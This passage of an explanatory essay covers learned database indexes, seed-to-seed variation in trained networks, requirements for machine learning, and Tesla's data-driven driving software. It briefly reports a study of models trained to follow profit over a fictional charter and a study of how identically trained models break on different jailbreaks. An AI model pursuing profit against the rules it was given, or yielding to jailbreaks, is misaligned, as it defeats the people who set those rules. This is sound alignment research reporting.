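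Kraska and colleagues' first attempt failed. They trained a ReLU network with two layers of 32 units on the timestamps of 200 million web requests. Estimating one position took about 80,000 nanoseconds, before any search, while a B-tree needed about 300 in total. Much of the delay came from TensorFlow, which Google had designed for far larger models. The network also learned the overall shape of the data easily but struggled to reduce its error from thousands of positions to hundreds.

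They solved this by using many small models in two stages. With a million keys and 1,000 second-stage models, a key with a first estimate of 637,000 goes to model 637. That model, trained only on the keys sent to it, gives the final estimate and has its own recorded error. An error in the first estimate does no harm, because the same arithmetic assigns a key to the same second-stage model during training and lookup. The researchers also generated C++ code from the trained models, which cut the time for a simple model to about 30 nanoseconds.

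The table compares the fastest B-tree with the fastest learned index on each dataset.

| Keys | B-tree | Learned index | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudes of places on a map | 265 ns, 13.11 MB | 82 ns, 1.53 MB | 69% |
| Times of requests to a university website | 260 ns, 12.98 MB | 126 ns, 3.05 MB | 52% |
| Artificial numbers, log-normal distribution | 263 ns, 12.46 MB | 146 ns, 3.05 MB | 44% |
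| Document names (text) | 1,247 ns, 13.11 MB | 1,155 ns, 1.22 MB | 7% |

The paper's headline figure, up to 70% faster than B-trees tuned for the processor's cache, comes from the map data. The three numeric datasets had about 200 million keys each, and the text dataset had 10 million. The website's request times were almost a worst case for the method because they follow lectures, lunch breaks and holidays. The order-of-magnitude saving in memory is easiest to see with 10,000 second-stage models, which took 0.15 MB and were still faster than the B-tree on all three numeric datasets. On text, five of the seven versions tested were slower than the fastest B-tree. All the keys were in memory, and none were added or changed during the tests.

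Neural networks contributed less to this than the paper's abstract suggests. In the second stage, linear models worked best on the numeric data. In a further test on the artificial numbers, Kraska and colleagues also replaced the neural networks in the first stage with a linear formula in the key, its logarithm and its square. This index took 105 nanoseconds, though part of the improvement came from running it without their slower testing framework. A linear model is technically a network with no hidden layers, but it has only a slope and an intercept, which anyone can read.

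The design also allows for data that no model fits. If the largest error of a second-stage model exceeds a chosen limit, the program replaces that model with a B-tree. In the worst case the whole index becomes a B-tree, which limits the lookup time.

### Replies from people who build databases

The database researcher Thomas Neumann answered within weeks, in Database Architects' *The Case for B-Tree Index Structures* (2017). He asked why the job needed a neural network, since there are many ways to approximate a curve. A B-tree's pages already contain keys and their positions, so a program can draw a straight line between two neighboring entries to estimate the position of a key between them. His modified B-tree took 156 to 171 nanoseconds on the artificial numbers, against 152 to 178 for the learned indexes in the original paper. He warned that the two sets of figures came from different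 machines and different code. The warning was justified, because when Kraska and colleagues tested a B-tree of this kind for a later version of their paper, it took 280 nanoseconds on the same kind of data.

Stanford DAWN's *Don't Throw Out Your Algorithms Book Just Yet* (2018) reports an experiment on hash tables, although people often cite it as a rebuttal of the B-tree result. A hash table computes a scrambled slot number from each key, which makes it fast for finding single records but useless for range searches. The 2017 paper had trained models to spread keys more evenly over the slots. The Stanford researchers instead used cuckoo hashing, an existing method that gives each key two possible places and puts it in the emptier one. Their table required no training, was nearly twice as fast as the learned version, and left 1% of its slots empty, compared with 5% to 20% for the learned version.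 For range searches, they referred readers to Neumann.

Neumann and Tim Kraska then worked with Marcus, Kipf and colleagues on *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020). They left out artificial data because a model can trivially learn a distribution generated by a known formula. Their four real datasets, each with 200 million keys, were the popularity of books on Amazon, Facebook user IDs, the times of Wikipedia edits, and map locations from OpenStreetMap. On shortened Amazon keys, the two-stage learned index took 181 nanoseconds and 48 MB at its fastest, while the B-tree took 482 nanoseconds and 166 MB. Learned indexes gave the best combinations of speed and size at all index sizes on the Facebook data, and up to about 100 MB on the Amazon and Wikipedia data.

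The learned indexes performed poorly on the OpenStreetMap data, which represents each place on the globe as a single number by following a winding curve. The resulting numbers are erratic even over short stretches. A simple lookup table beat both the learned indexes and the traditional trees at nearly every size. The learned indexes still returned a valid search range for every key.

This joint benchmark showed that the 2017 gains were real on read-only data in memory, but it didn't explain where they come from. In *Hist-Tree*, Crotty argues that learned indexes gain their advantage mainly from assumptions that the competing structures don't fully exploit, such as the data already being sorted. Crotty designed a traditional structure that makes the same assumptions and reports that it can outperform the learned ones.

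### When the data change

Adding a record to a sorted array moves every later record by one place. If a shop adds 1,000 orders near the beginning, a model that was off by at most 200 places may now be off by 1,200, and a search that still used the old limit would miss records. The guarantee therefore depends on code that keeps the limit up to date.

Several designs reduce this problem. ALEX leaves gaps in its arrays for new keys, XIndex collects new keys in separate buffers, and LIPP puts each key exactly where the model predicts, adding a new node when two keys collide. *HIRE* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such indexes generally use straight-line segments because retraining a complex model after updates takes too much computation. Like the 2017 hybrid, HIRE uses nodes similar to a B-tree's where the keys don't follow a line.

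In *NeurBench*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how indexes perform when new keys are distributed differently from the old ones. They built each index on one set of Facebook keys, then inserted and deleted keys, keeping the total constant, until the distribution had shifted by a chosen amount on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). All three learned indexes (XIndex, ALEX and LIPP) slowed down as the shift grew, while the speed of the B+-tree, a common kind of B-tree, stayed fairly steady. At a shift of 0.5, the average search range at the end of a lookup had grown from 4.6 to 12.8 in XIndex and from 3.4 to 4.2 in ALEX, but only from 3.5 to 3.7 in the B+-tree. LIPP slowed the most because collisions made its tree deeper.

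This problem is milder than the one the translation systems had with inputs unlike their training data, because an unfamiliar key only makes a learned index's search take longer.

When many users add records at once, a learned index can finish sooner than a B+-tree but have more slow insertions. In *Synchronized Rebuilds*, Namuganga and Bindschaedler (2026) ran 13 indexes more than 4,000 times. In one test, they loaded 100 million keys and then added 300 million more using 16 threads. A concurrent version of ALEX finished in 17.2 seconds and the B+-tree in 25.5. But 70,928 of ALEX's insertions took longer than 100 microseconds, about ten times the B+-tree's 6,943.

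The delays came in bursts whose timing Namuganga and Bindschaedler could calculate from three constants in the source code. ALEX initially fills every array to 70% and rebuilds an array once it is 80% full, so all the arrays reach the limit at about the same time, when the number of keys has grown by a factor of 0.8/0.7. An index that starts with 100 million keys reaches this point at 114.3 million. Rebuilding leaves the arrays 60% full, so the next burst comes after the number of keys grows by a further factor of 0.8/0.6, to 152.4 million. In a run with one thread, 89% of the slow insertions fell in the predicted periods. Holding new keys in a temporary buffer during a rebuild and moving the rebuilding to background threads, both old database techniques, cut the slow insertions in the 16-thread test to 4,029 without changing the models.

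Three of the five concurrent learned indexes also lost keys or stopped making progress. Two of them, XIndex and FINEdex, ran with a substitute for one of Intel's mathematical routines, which may have contributed to their failures. The third, the concurrent ALEX, used no such substitute, yet in three of eight demanding runs its released version lost between 19% and 92% of the keys the researchers sampled, and in another run it crashed.

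The keys were lost because of defects in the code around the models. When the tree grew at the top, the code failed to update each branch's record of its depth, and a later rebuild could then overwrite the links to neighboring branches. In another case, rounding placed a key on one side of a boundary while lookups searched the other side. After the researchers corrected the defects, lookups found every key in all 120 test runs. The standard benchmark had missed the losses because it counted the insertions that an index reported as successful and never read the keys back.

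A learned index can thus lose data. A bad prediction by itself only slows the index down, but that guarantee depends on the hand-written code being correct. People fixed the error through ordinary debugging. They read the code, found the wrong step and changed it, without having to collect better keys.

### What databases use

A wrong estimate takes longer to correct when the data are on disk, because the program may have to fetch another block. Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues (2020), in *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database*, avoided this problem in Bigtable, Google's distributed storage system. They fitted a straight line that estimates how many bytes come before each key, then wrote each record into the block the line predicted. The prediction is always right because it determined where the record was stored. A poor fit only makes the blocks uneven in size.

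In their test, the average time to find a record fell by 36% and the number of lookups per second rose by 55%, mainly because the index was small enough that the system no longer had to fetch parts of it from disk. The keys were random whole numbers, which are presumably easy to fit with a straight line, although the researchers mentioned similar early results with other keys. They called the results preliminary and did not report using the index in Google's live service.

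Vashisth and Kemme (2026), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB*, wrote that learned indexes were "not yet used in production systems". They studied RocksDB, a storage program that Meta, Uber and Netflix use. RocksDB collects new records in a small table in memory, writes the full table to disk and starts an empty one. In their test, RocksDB replaced the table about every 0.4 seconds, but the learned index ALEX needed roughly three times as long to adapt to the keys. They solved this by reusing the structure of an earlier table. For the files on disk, they trained straight-line segments on the first key of each block to predict which block held a key, with an error of at most one block. They then fetched the predicted block and its two neighbors in a single read. Their version handled up to 1.3 times as many writes as plain RocksDB and up to 1.77 times as many reads.

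Learned indexes save machine time and memory. B-trees already exist and work on any keys, so switching to a learned index saves programmers little work, and fitting it into an existing database creates extra work for them. The makers of ScyllaDB, another database, chose a traditional structure, the trie, as the default index for new data files in its 2026.2 release. A trie is a tree that branches on successive pieces of the key.

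RocksDB itself has moved a small step toward the learned approach. RocksDB's *interpolation search* (2026), an announcement on the project's website, describes an optional alternative to binary search. Where binary search always tries the middle, interpolation search tries

low + (high − low) × (wanted key − lowest key) / (highest key − lowest key)

where low and high are the positions at the two ends of the remaining range. With the keys 0 to 1,023 and a search for 900, the formula goes straight to position 900, while binary search takes about ten steps. On evenly spread keys it raised the number of lookups per second by 9.2%. On very uneven keys it could be much slower than binary search, so RocksDB has an automatic mode that measures the gaps between keys when it writes a file and uses the formula only where they are regular enough. Binary search is still the default, though the developers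 plan to switch on the automatic mode after a few more releases. The formula draws a straight line through the two ends of the range, as Neumann proposed for B-trees in 2017, and it needs no training.

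## Image classifiers that differ only in their random starting point

A learned index can tolerate a rough model because ordinary code corrects its estimate. An image classifier has no such correction step, so the network's label is the final answer. If the dataset, architecture and loss function are the classifier's source code, training twice from the same source should give two programs that do the same thing. Researchers can test this by changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The seed usually determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples, but it is unrelated to what the program is meant to do.

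### Fifty trainings of one network

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, 50 times, each time with a different random seed (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images, and repeated its final training on ImageNet 30 times. The BiT copies differed in more than the seed, because the researchers also drew the starting weights for that stage in three different ways.

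The copies were nearly equally accurate on held-out photographs. ResNet-50 labeled 75.9% of them correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of the copies were within 0.11 points of the average. The researchers then tested the copies on corrupted versions of the same photographs, such as pixelated ones, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings and arrangements. The table gives the average accuracy on each test and the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

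| Test photographs | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on clean ones, and the BiT copies showed a similar increase on photographs with changed contrast. The increase was much smaller on ObjectNet and on photographs with changed brightness.

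Most of the loss in accuracy was common to all the copies. Pixelation cut ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 points, so no choice of random seed would have prevented a large drop. That drop could come from a mismatch between the training photographs and the pixelated ones. The mismatch does not explain the differences between the copies, because they all trained on the same photographs.

The copies also disagreed on clean photographs. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16% of the held-out photographs on average, although each labeled about 76% correctly. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 51% of the photographs.

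### Why a held-out test cannot choose

D'Amour and colleagues give underspecification a formal definition. Let P be the distribution that the training examples come from, and let F be all the programs the architecture allows. The expected loss of a program f is its average loss over examples (x, y) drawn from P:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

If R_min is the lowest expected loss that any program in F can reach, and ε is a margin too small to matter, the near-best programs form the set

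F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different programs from this set. A held-out test estimates R(f), which is nearly the same for all of them, so they get nearly the same score. A larger test estimates R(f) more precisely, but their values of R(f) still differ by at most ε. R(f) gives no weight to inputs that P never produces, which is why the cubics in the squaring example could differ so much at 10.

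In the ImageNet experiment, the copies' small differences in held-out accuracy were about what chance would produce, and they did little to predict which copies would do best on corrupted photographs. A team that trained 50 copies and kept the one with the best held-out score would be picking almost at random for performance on pixelated photographs.

The problem does not require a large network. D'Amour and colleagues also demonstrate it with a standard model of an epidemic that has only two adjustable numbers: β, how many people each patient infects per day at the start, and D, how many days a patient stays infectious. Early on, the number of patients grows exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so data from the first weeks determine only this difference. Take β = 0.2 with D = 10, and β = 0.6 with D = 2. Both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day and fit the early data equally well. In a population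 of N people, the largest number infected at one time is

N × (1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD))

For a city of a million, this is about 153,000 with the first pair of values and 15,000 with the second. The pair that gradient descent finds depends on its starting value of D. Holding back data from some of the early days as a test would not help. Epidemiologists solve the problem by using other information, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

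### Retinas, voices and brackets

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test on two medical systems designed for real clinics. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the starting weights for their final training. Their ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, so its results would vary more by chance. But the researchers calculated that chance would produce such a large difference less than 1% of the time. In one pair of copies, the predicted probabilities of disease were about equally trustworthy for four familiar camera types, but one copy's were clearly more trustworthy than the other's for the new type.

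The evidence from ten copies of a skin-condition classifier is weaker. The copies' accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but this was hard to attribute to chance for only one, type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin color (p = 0.03). The researchers called the result exploratory.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a much larger effect in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they fine-tuned a speech model with six seeds. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed affected only the order of the examples and which connections training switched off at random (dropout). On held-out recordings, the share of words the runs got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, it differed by 8.57 points, and the run with the best held-out score did worst. On a third collection,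 the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between seeds. Turning off dropout removed only part of the variation, so the order of the examples was probably the main cause.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They trained 100 copies of a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the held-out test, but they relied on gender stereotypes about professions to different degrees. The correlation between a copy's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

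In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 complete training runs of small language models, ten for each of five sizes. Nearly all runs of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but they agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the requests a small model refuses depend more on the particular run of pretraining, the long first stage of training, than on the data used in it.

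A small artificial task makes it easier to see what the programs are doing. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid training string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, as in "(())", while every invalid one met neither condition. A network could therefore count brackets or check the nesting. All 270 scored at least 99% on held-out strings. The researchers then tried strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but the wrong order. Some networks consistently accepted these strings and others consistently rejected them. A third group judged them by the first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed the held-out test if they had used it there.

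The 270 networks also differed in depth and in weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, and these differences mattered more than the seed. But networks with two or three layers could learn either the counting rule or the nesting rule, depending partly on the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar split among networks trained to add numbers. When the numbers were longer than those in training, some runs of the same setup succeeded and others failed, with few in between.

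### What C leaves undefined

Two C compilers turn the same source code into different machine instructions, so different weights alone do not refute the comparison between training and compiling. But if both compilers are correct, their programs must give the same results wherever the C standard defines them. The standard leaves some choices to compiler makers, such as how many bits an ordinary integer has, and they have to document what they chose.

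For some operations, however, the C standard imposes no requirements, and C programmers call this undefined behavior. Suppose the largest ordinary integer is 2,147,483,647, and a program checks whether x + 1 is greater than x. For any smaller x, the answer must be yes. If x is already at the maximum, the addition overflows and the result is undefined. The standard then allows one compiler to let the sum wrap around to a large negative number, which makes the answer no, and another to assume that overflow never happens and replace the whole check with yes.

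Undefined behavior in C is the closest parallel to what a network does on inputs unlike its training data. The source code or dataset doesn't determine the result, so the result depends on details of compilation or training that the programmer did not choose. But C programmers can find out where undefined behavior begins. The C standard explicitly identifies most of the operations that cause it, and a programmer can check that x is below the maximum before adding 1. A dataset doesn't mark such a boundary; ImageNet, for example, doesn't indicate how much pixelation is too much, and the network labels a hopelessly pixelated photograph just as it does a clear one.

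The parallel with C compilers also makes networks look more reliable on familiar inputs than they are. Two correct compilers must produce the same results for ordinary additions. D'Amour and colleagues describe a good held-out score as a contract about average performance on future data from the same distribution. It doesn't guarantee the answer for any particular photograph, so two copies of a classifier could both meet the contract and still disagree about 16% of the photographs.

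Training several copies of a network from different random starting points can partly show where the data and loss function leave the answer open. If the copies disagree about an input, the training did not settle the answer, much as different results from two compilers can reveal undefined behavior in a C program. D'Amour and colleagues note that groups of networks trained this way are effective at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the copies may have learned the same mistake.

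### Test data as requirements

Engineers who build software for cars or hospitals normally specify what the system must do (the requirements) and then how it will do it (the design). In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), who worked at the car-parts maker DENSO, proposed treating the test data as the requirements specification for a machine learning system and the training data as its design specification. They found both lacking in current practice.

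Test data usually come from the same collection as the training data, so they reflect whatever the developers gathered, and nobody knows how closely they match the conditions in which the system will operate. Kuwajima and colleagues wanted engineers to specify those conditions before collecting test data to match. In their example for a self-driving car, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. Each condition has its own required accuracy, such as recognizing 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% at night.

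Kuwajima and colleagues considered the missing design specification unavoidable, since engineers can't specify the weights in advance. Engineers can design the training data instead, but the researchers knew of no widely accepted process for doing so. They also advised recording the random seed so that others could reproduce the training, which in effect makes the seed part of the source code.

*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023), citing earlier work, describes developers who tried to detect Covid-19 in chest scans during the pandemic. They used a popular dataset of children's scans as the comparison group for their Covid patients, so their networks learned to tell adults from children instead of detecting the disease.

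A held-out test on the same collection of scans would have made these networks look like good Covid detectors, and retraining with other seeds would probably not have exposed the fault. If the patients were nearly all adults, age separated the two groups almost perfectly, whereas the disease does not show up in every infected person's lungs. The age detector would then have had a lower loss than a real Covid detector, and training would have favored it with any seed. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and reserve "underspecification" for the case where the right program scores as well as the wrong ones and training may return a wrong one. A written requirement that the system recognize healthy adults as healthy would have fixed the fault, because the developers would have had to find scans of healthy adults.

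Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that anyone can write complete requirements for such tasks. No usable specification picks out exactly the images that contain stop signs, even though it is easy to ask for them. Berry proposes specifying instead how to measure the system, what scores are acceptable and how people will use the results. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign, and a classifier returns 400 images, 190 of them correctly. It has found 95% of the images with signs, but more than half of the images it returned have none. This is acceptable for collecting pictures to train another network, because people can remove the mistakes. In a self-driving car, it would cause needless stops and perhaps rear-end collisions. The test data and scores are the same in both cases, so test data alone can't be the requirements.

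### Varied data, larger models and added constraints

One possible remedy is to give training more information, so that fewer programs fit. D'Amour and colleagues expected that this need not reduce held-out accuracy, because some of the near-best programs may already meet the added requirements. In a preliminary experiment, they removed time stamps from the inputs to a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Some copies of the model had relied on the time stamps much more than others. Without them, the model did just as well on the held-out test.

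More varied data can help, and in one simple case there is a proof. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a task in which a trigger symbol appears twice in a sequence, and the network must repeat the symbol that followed it the first time. In the training data, that symbol was always exactly in the middle of the sequence. A network could therefore look for the trigger or simply copy the middle symbol. Each training sequence had ℓ irrelevant symbols before the first trigger and ℓ more before the second. If q(ℓ) is the share of sequences with a given ℓ, the measure of variety is

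R = max[q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ[q(ℓ)/ℓ]

where a lower R means more variety. If ℓ is always 10, R is 1. If ℓ is spread evenly from 10 to 19, R is about 0.14. Kawata and colleagues proved that when R is low enough, the network learns to look for the trigger and also succeeds when the symbol is not in the middle. When R is too high, it fails on some of those sequences. The proof covers a one-layer network and a simplified form of training.

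Varying the sequence lengths changed which program training arrived at, but it did not shrink the set of programs that fit, since copying the middle symbol was still right on every training sequence. The variety therefore worked through the network's inductive bias.

Ginjala and colleagues found that more speech data did not consistently reduce the effect of the seed. With 460 hours of clean recordings, changing the seed had a larger effect than changing how strongly the model compresses the audio, a major design choice, in 23 of 30 fairness comparisons. With 960 hours, which included more varied recordings, this was true in only 6 of 30. But increasing the clean speech from 100 to 460 hours had made the differences between seeds about 37% larger. The experiment could not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

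The evidence on larger models is also mixed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much copies of a language model differed in their next-word probabilities. Early in training, the copies' predictions became less similar. The larger models' predictions later became more similar again, but the smallest model's never did, and rare words still produced the most disagreement. The largest model had 410 million weights, which is small by current standards. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports that on a coding test, the standard deviation across three seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion weights and at most about 0.5 points for models with 32 billion.

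For image generators, however, *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that the standard deviation stayed at 1% to 2% of the average quality score at every model size. Two copies with similar average scores may still be different programs. When Ginjala and colleagues tried three seeds on a speech model four times as large, the error rates differed by 0.06 points on held-out recordings and by 2.66 points on Common Voice.

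The clearest improvement comes from building a known fact into the architecture. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares five pairs of networks, each pair with its own seeds, on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into position. In each pair, one network's architecture guarantees that its output changes to match when the input rotates, while the other network had to learn this from examples. At orientations absent from training, the error of the ordinary networks rose by 4.5 to 15.2 degrees, while that of the constrained networks rose by at most 0.3 degrees. The constraint does shrink the set of programs, because it rules out those that treat a rotated block differently. But a person had to know about the symmetry and write it into the design.

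People can also write many requirements as logical rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe six networks that label road scenes and were tested against 243 rules. One rule, for example, is that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. At least 89% of the networks' predictions broke at least one rule. Other researchers have built networks that are guaranteed to obey such rules, which amounts to putting some Software 1.0 back into the program.

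Motives are harder to write as rules. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained some language models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fictional charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned the models to choose ships for trading runs. In every example, the most profitable choice was also the one the charter required, so the examples fitted both motives. The documents determined which motive the models followed. When the charter and profit later called for different choices, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

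The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive. Charter-following in the first group fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the second fell from 92% to 46%. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to instill motives with documents, but more encouraging for programming by examples, because a few examples that distinguished between two programs outweighed 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of other training. However, developers have to know which two programs they need to tell apart before they can choose such examples.

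## Tesla's driving software and repair by collecting more examples

To collect examples that distinguish the right program from a wrong one, developers first have to find situations where the two behave differently. Tesla has an unusual advantage in finding them because its customers' cars keep running into situations that the training data missed. Karpathy also knew this case firsthand, having worked on Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot.

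### How networks replaced the C++

In his 2025 talk, Karpathy recalled that Autopilot at first used neural networks only to recognize things in images. A large amount of C++ code handled the other steps in turning the car's inputs into steering and acceleration. As the networks grew, they took over functions that programmers had written by hand, and the team deleted that code.

His example was combining information from different cameras and moments. A truck that overtakes the car may appear partly in one camera and partly in another, then vanish for a second behind a van. Hand-written code needs rules for matching the pieces of the truck and tracking it while it is hidden, and every such rule has exceptions. A network that receives all the images together can learn from examples how to combine them.

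The largest known deletion of code came after Karpathy had left Tesla, in the company's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD handles city streets as well as highways, but a driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over. InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* reports that Musk said during the drive that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had "basically none of that". For instance, version 12 had no line that mentioned roundabouts, which version 11 had handled with explicit code.

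Tesla calls the new design end-to-end, meaning that one network turns camera images into driving commands. Sanchez, in *Tesla rolls out FSD v12 beta*, describes a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips. The 300,000 lines were therefore the code that drove the car in cities, and much other software remained, such as the code that warns the driver. Fortune (2025) reported that hand-written rules controlled the rest of the driving until the end of September 2024, months after the change in cities. The line count comes from Musk and, like Google's, measures code rather than work. Musk added that the network needed a lot of training data and millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

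### Wipers that started in tunnels

Karpathy explained in a 2018 talk how Tesla found and fixed its networks' mistakes. According to Collins's notes, *Software 2.0 by Andrej Karpathy*, he called the system a "data engine". Tesla's cars could supply practically unlimited data, but the company had to pay for labels, so the problem was deciding what to label. One fault he mentioned was that the windshield wipers came on in tunnels. The data engine would deal with this fault as follows, with some details filled in for illustration.

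Somebody first has to notice the fault, perhaps because drivers complain or recordings show people switching the wipers off seconds after they start. An engineer then writes a trigger, a small piece of ordinary code that picks out similar moments, such as when the wipers start by themselves while the map shows the car in a tunnel. Cars across the fleet run the trigger and send back short clips.

The trigger saves most of the labeling. If one clip in 10,000 shows a tunnel, people would have to look through about ten million random clips to find 1,000 that do. If half of the clips the trigger picks out show tunnels, they have to look through only 2,000.

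Labelers then mark whether each windshield is wet. If all the new examples showed dry windshields, a network that never wipes in tunnels would fit them as well as one that recognizes water on glass. But a car that has just driven in from a storm needs its wipers, so the engineers also need clips of wet windshields in tunnels. This trigger would miss those clips whenever the wipers were already running as the car drove in, so someone has to think of that case and write a second trigger.

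Next, the team retrains the network on the old and new clips together and compares it with the version already in the cars. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, because if only one clip in 10,000 shows a tunnel, a network that gets every tunnel wrong loses just 0.01 percentage points. The team needs a separate test set of tunnel clips to check the repair, and others for rain, snow and low sun to check for regressions, where the repair has made something else worse. If the new version does well on all of these, Tesla sends it to the cars. The trigger keeps running to show whether the fault has become rarer, and the remaining failures go into the next round.

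In hand-written wiper software, a programmer could add a rule that keeps the wipers off in tunnels. The rule would take minutes to write and anyone could read it, but a driver coming in from a storm would still need the wipers, and that exception would require another rule. Fixing a single fault through the data loop takes longer, but the same procedure works for wipers, lane lines and traffic lights, and most of the people who carry it out don't need to know how to program. A round of it may not succeed, though, as when superhuman Go programs kept a weakness even after their developers had added examples of it.

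### Who does the programming

In his talks, Karpathy describes the same split between labelers and programmers as in his essay. According to Full Stack Deep Learning's notes, *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)*, the programmers maintain tools for viewing the data, editing labels, finding likely mistakes, flagging disagreements between labelers and suggesting what to label next. Collins's notes add that tools for this kind of programming did not exist yet and had to be written.

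Labeling was full-time work and harder than it may sound, because lane lines differ around the world, cars come in many shapes, and even traffic lights can be ambiguous. Karpathy wanted labelers to be able to pass a confusing case to someone else, who would settle it. That person might have to decide, for example, whether a traffic light that is switched off for repairs counts as a traffic light. The decision becomes a rule that labelers apply to thousands of pictures, so making it is close to conventional programming, though most labelers only apply rules that others made.

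They also affect the program less directly. The abstract of one of Karpathy's talks, Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, describes developers as curating datasets "which indirectly influence the code". A C++ programmer can usually follow what a changed line does, but a labeler who changes a label has to wait for the next training run, and even then can't separate that label's effect from the effects of the others.

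Neither set of notes gives headcounts, so they don't show that Tesla needed only a few programmers. Both also leave out work that every software project needs. In an interview that Collins also summarizes, Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift, said trained software still needs testing, deployment and validation. Besides labelers and programmers, Tesla needs computers for training and the fleet itself. Its customers pay for the fleet, and they show where the software fails each time they take over from it. As with Google's translated sentences, much of the saving comes from using examples that people produce while doing something else.

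Version 12 of Tesla's driving software probably relies even more on collecting examples. If a network learns from clips of people driving, the recorded steering and pedal movements are the desired outputs, so nobody has to outline every car and lane line by hand. People still have to choose which drivers and which moments the network should imitate.

### The rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla released a function called "rolling stop", which let cars pass through some intersections without stopping completely. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, lists seven conditions for doing so. The driver had to have enabled the function. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour, with good visibility and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists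 detected nearby. All the roads meeting there had to have speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition was not met, the car would stop.

Tesla discussed the rolling-stop function with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 cars, but owners only had to install a software update, planned for early February, that turned the function off. Programmers had written the rolling stop as a separate function, so Tesla could explain exactly when it would operate and remove it without collecting new driving data. Tesla knew of no collisions that the function had caused.

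In the version 12 demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign and rolled over the line. According to InsideEVs, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people in the company's data stop fully. One incident doesn't show how often version 12 did this. But a network that imitates ordinary drivers would probably roll through stop signs, and it has no rolling-stop function that Tesla could switch off. To train the habit away, Tesla would have to favor examples from the rare drivers who stop. At a rate of 0.5%, it would need two million approaches to stop signs to find 10,000 full stops. Alternatively, Tesla could add a hand-written rule around the network, which would bring back a little of the deleted code.

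Code was usually harder to control than the recall suggests. In February 2023, before version 12, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD because the system could act unsafely around intersections. Examples included driving straight on from a turn-only lane, failing to stop completely and not always following speed limits (Fortune, 2023). Tesla's programmers could read the code behind much of this behavior, but that did not prevent the faults. This gives some support to Warden's argument that nobody fully understood large old systems either.

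### Red lights and a fix in Maryland

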